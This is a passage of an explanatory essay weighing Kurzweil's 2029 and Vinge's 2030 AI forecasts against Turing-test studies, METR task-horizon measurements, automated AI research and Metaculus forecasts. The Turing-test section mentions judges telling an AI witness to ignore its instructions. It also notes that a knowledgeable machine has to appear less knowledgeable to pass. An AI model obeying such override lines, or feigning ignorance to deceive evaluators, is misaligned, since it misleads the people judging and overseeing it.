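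This is weaker evidence than the length of the games suggests. The judges typically asked only five questions, and each participant also had to answer someone else's in the same session. The model was also instructed to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. There were only 36 games, and the results from the 33 judges who reached a decision are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 68 per cent, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

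Some methods of questioning worked better than others. In Finland, judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, while those who probed known weaknesses of language models did fairly well. Jones and Bergen found that their most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. The wager's judges could learn such methods, though AI companies could train their models to handle them.

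*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute studies. The original judges were right in about 55 per cent of them, while GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right in 89 per cent. So the models' writing contained traces that most people missed. The wager's judges probably can't use such a detector, because the rules require human judges whose intelligence is not enhanced by computers, even external ones.

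Judges also do better when they can hear the candidates. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73 per cent of the time. The bet is confined to text, so this result doesn't affect it, but it shows how much the restriction helps a machine.

### Why passing would not establish human-level ability

Under the wager's rules, a computer that passes the Turing test counts as having demonstrated human-level intelligence. Turing reasoned that a judge could ask about almost anything, so a machine would need very broad abilities to keep up. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor also stressed how demanding the test is. He thought human conversation depended on having a body, feelings and a life, which a machine could not learn about well enough from text.

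The experiments count against Kapor's argument. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies in San Diego, probably because models are trained on a great deal of writing about both. His argument may still hold for specialists. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which the model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

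A more serious problem is that most judges don't test for intelligence. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human 23 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the far more capable GPT-4o. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

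Judges who took ignorance as a sign of humanity were often right, so a very knowledgeable machine has to appear less knowledgeable to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how closely a machine matches people's idea of a human and provides at most indirect evidence of intelligence. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a stricter version, with better interfaces and more carefully chosen participants, would require intelligence across many tasks.

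Two hours of hostile questions would reveal much more than five minutes of small talk, but they would not show whether the candidate could learn a job over several months, notice its own mistakes and finish a project that nobody had fully described. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet even if his forecast of human-level AI failed. He could also lose it if a machine did most human work well but chatted in an unmistakably mechanical way.

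### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

For Vinge's date or either version of the 2045 forecast to prove correct, AI must do more than converse well. An intelligence explosion requires advances in AI to speed up further AI research.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes two signs that should make people stop assuming progress will be slow. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

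The research organisation METR has the best-known measure of progress towards the first sign. It records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

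Sixteen hours is two working days, so METR has not shown that AI can do projects lasting weeks. It has few tasks long enough to test this, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Employers also expect engineers to succeed much more than half the time, and real projects are often less clearly defined than test tasks.

Forecasts from this measure depend heavily on the growth rate. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, but several later estimates, including one by the forecasting group AI Futures, put it at about four. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, task length would reach about eight working months by the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven months, and almost twenty working years if it doubled every four. The second figure mainly shows how quickly an extrapolation goes beyond anything anyone has tested, but even the first would strongly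 support Kurzweil's date if it held outside software.

The figures for the second sign come from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, people still supervised the work, and no outsider has confirmed the numbers. OpenAI (2026) claimed in *Research acceleration* to have an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days, while people set the priorities.

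A share of the work is not the same as an increase in speed. If AI takes over a fraction *s* of a project and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

For *s* = 0.26, the speed-up is only 1.35 times. Automating half the work would double the speed, and a tenfold increase would require automating 90 per cent. A laboratory can do somewhat better by moving people to the remaining work, or worse if they spend their time correcting the AI. For example, language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but people had to direct them, check the facts and revise the text, so the share of words the models wrote is a poor measure of how much time they saved.

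In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops through which AI speeds up AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can still be very fast without it, because AI companies have also been buying far more computing power and hiring more researchers. If those were the only causes, progress would slow once companies could no longer fund that growth, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would continue even with a fixed number of chips and researchers.

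The finding counts more against 2030 than against 2045. A loop that is too weak today has about four years to strengthen before Vinge's limit, but 19 years before Kurzweil's date. It could become strong suddenly, because under the simple formula automating the last tenth of the work strengthens the loop more than automating the first nine-tenths. But that last tenth may include choosing problems and judging results, which have been the hardest to automate.

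### How the dates compare with current forecasts

Metaculus, where volunteers make forecasts, has two relevant questions. One is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on reading and mathematics tests, and master an old video game. The other is about the first general AI, which must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car, and meet further standards in knowledge and programming.

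In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) used a stricter threshold, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also asked when such AI would arrive, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI; Turing test passed | None | By 2029 |
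| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | None stated here | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047 (median) |

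The institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than the experts' unconditional forecasts. The median estimate of the chance of arrival before 2100 was 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of such AI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, so the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050. The institute has also warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress.

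Kurzweil's 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates, so it is an ordinary forecast by that website's standards but a very early one by the institute's. The question with the October 2032 date is settled only when a system meets every requirement, so the model car requirement could delay it long after a computer had passed the two-hour test. The date therefore doesn't mean that the volunteers expect Kurzweil to lose his bet.

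The researchers at AI Futures expect rapid change and base their forecasts partly on METR's measurements. If someone else extends the same trend and agrees with them, that agreement is therefore not independent evidence.

Other current opinions are further apart. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, which would fall inside Vinge's range. A month earlier, the economist John Quiggin had republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always said to be 20 years away. The comparison fits the many forecasters who kept choosing a date about 20 years ahead, but not Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 since 1999 and whose forecast is now 27 years closer to being tested.

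### A right date reached by another route

If a computer passes the wager's test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve full credit for the date but only partial credit for the reasoning. He was right that computing would become cheap. But *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that he told Kapor reverse-engineering the human brain would lead to programs that think like people. The models that have done well in these tests were instead trained on text, an approach he had mentioned in 2001 but did not prefer.

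The distinction affects how much a success in 2029 should raise confidence in the 2045 forecast. If engineers had copied the brain on schedule, that would have been evidence for his forecasts about brain scanning and tiny robots, which the 2045 forecast also depends on. A trained network that passes a text conversation test provides almost no evidence for them.

Those forecasts remain far from fulfilled. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil expects the robots to enter the brain through its capillaries. Researchers have studied such devices for delivering drugs, which is much simpler than exchanging signals with billions of nerve cells. Today's brain implants, such as Neuralink's, let paralysed people control a computer, but they don't make anyone more intelligent.

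The forecasts describe different events, so one could come true without another. Suppose AI research becomes self-sustaining in 2033 and produces machines far beyond human intelligence within two years, while human brains stay as they are. Good's intelligence explosion would then have happened, a few years after Vinge's deadline and about ten years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. If people instead connect their brains to computers in 2045 and machines never begin to improve themselves, Kurzweil's version of the singularity would have come true without Good's explosion.
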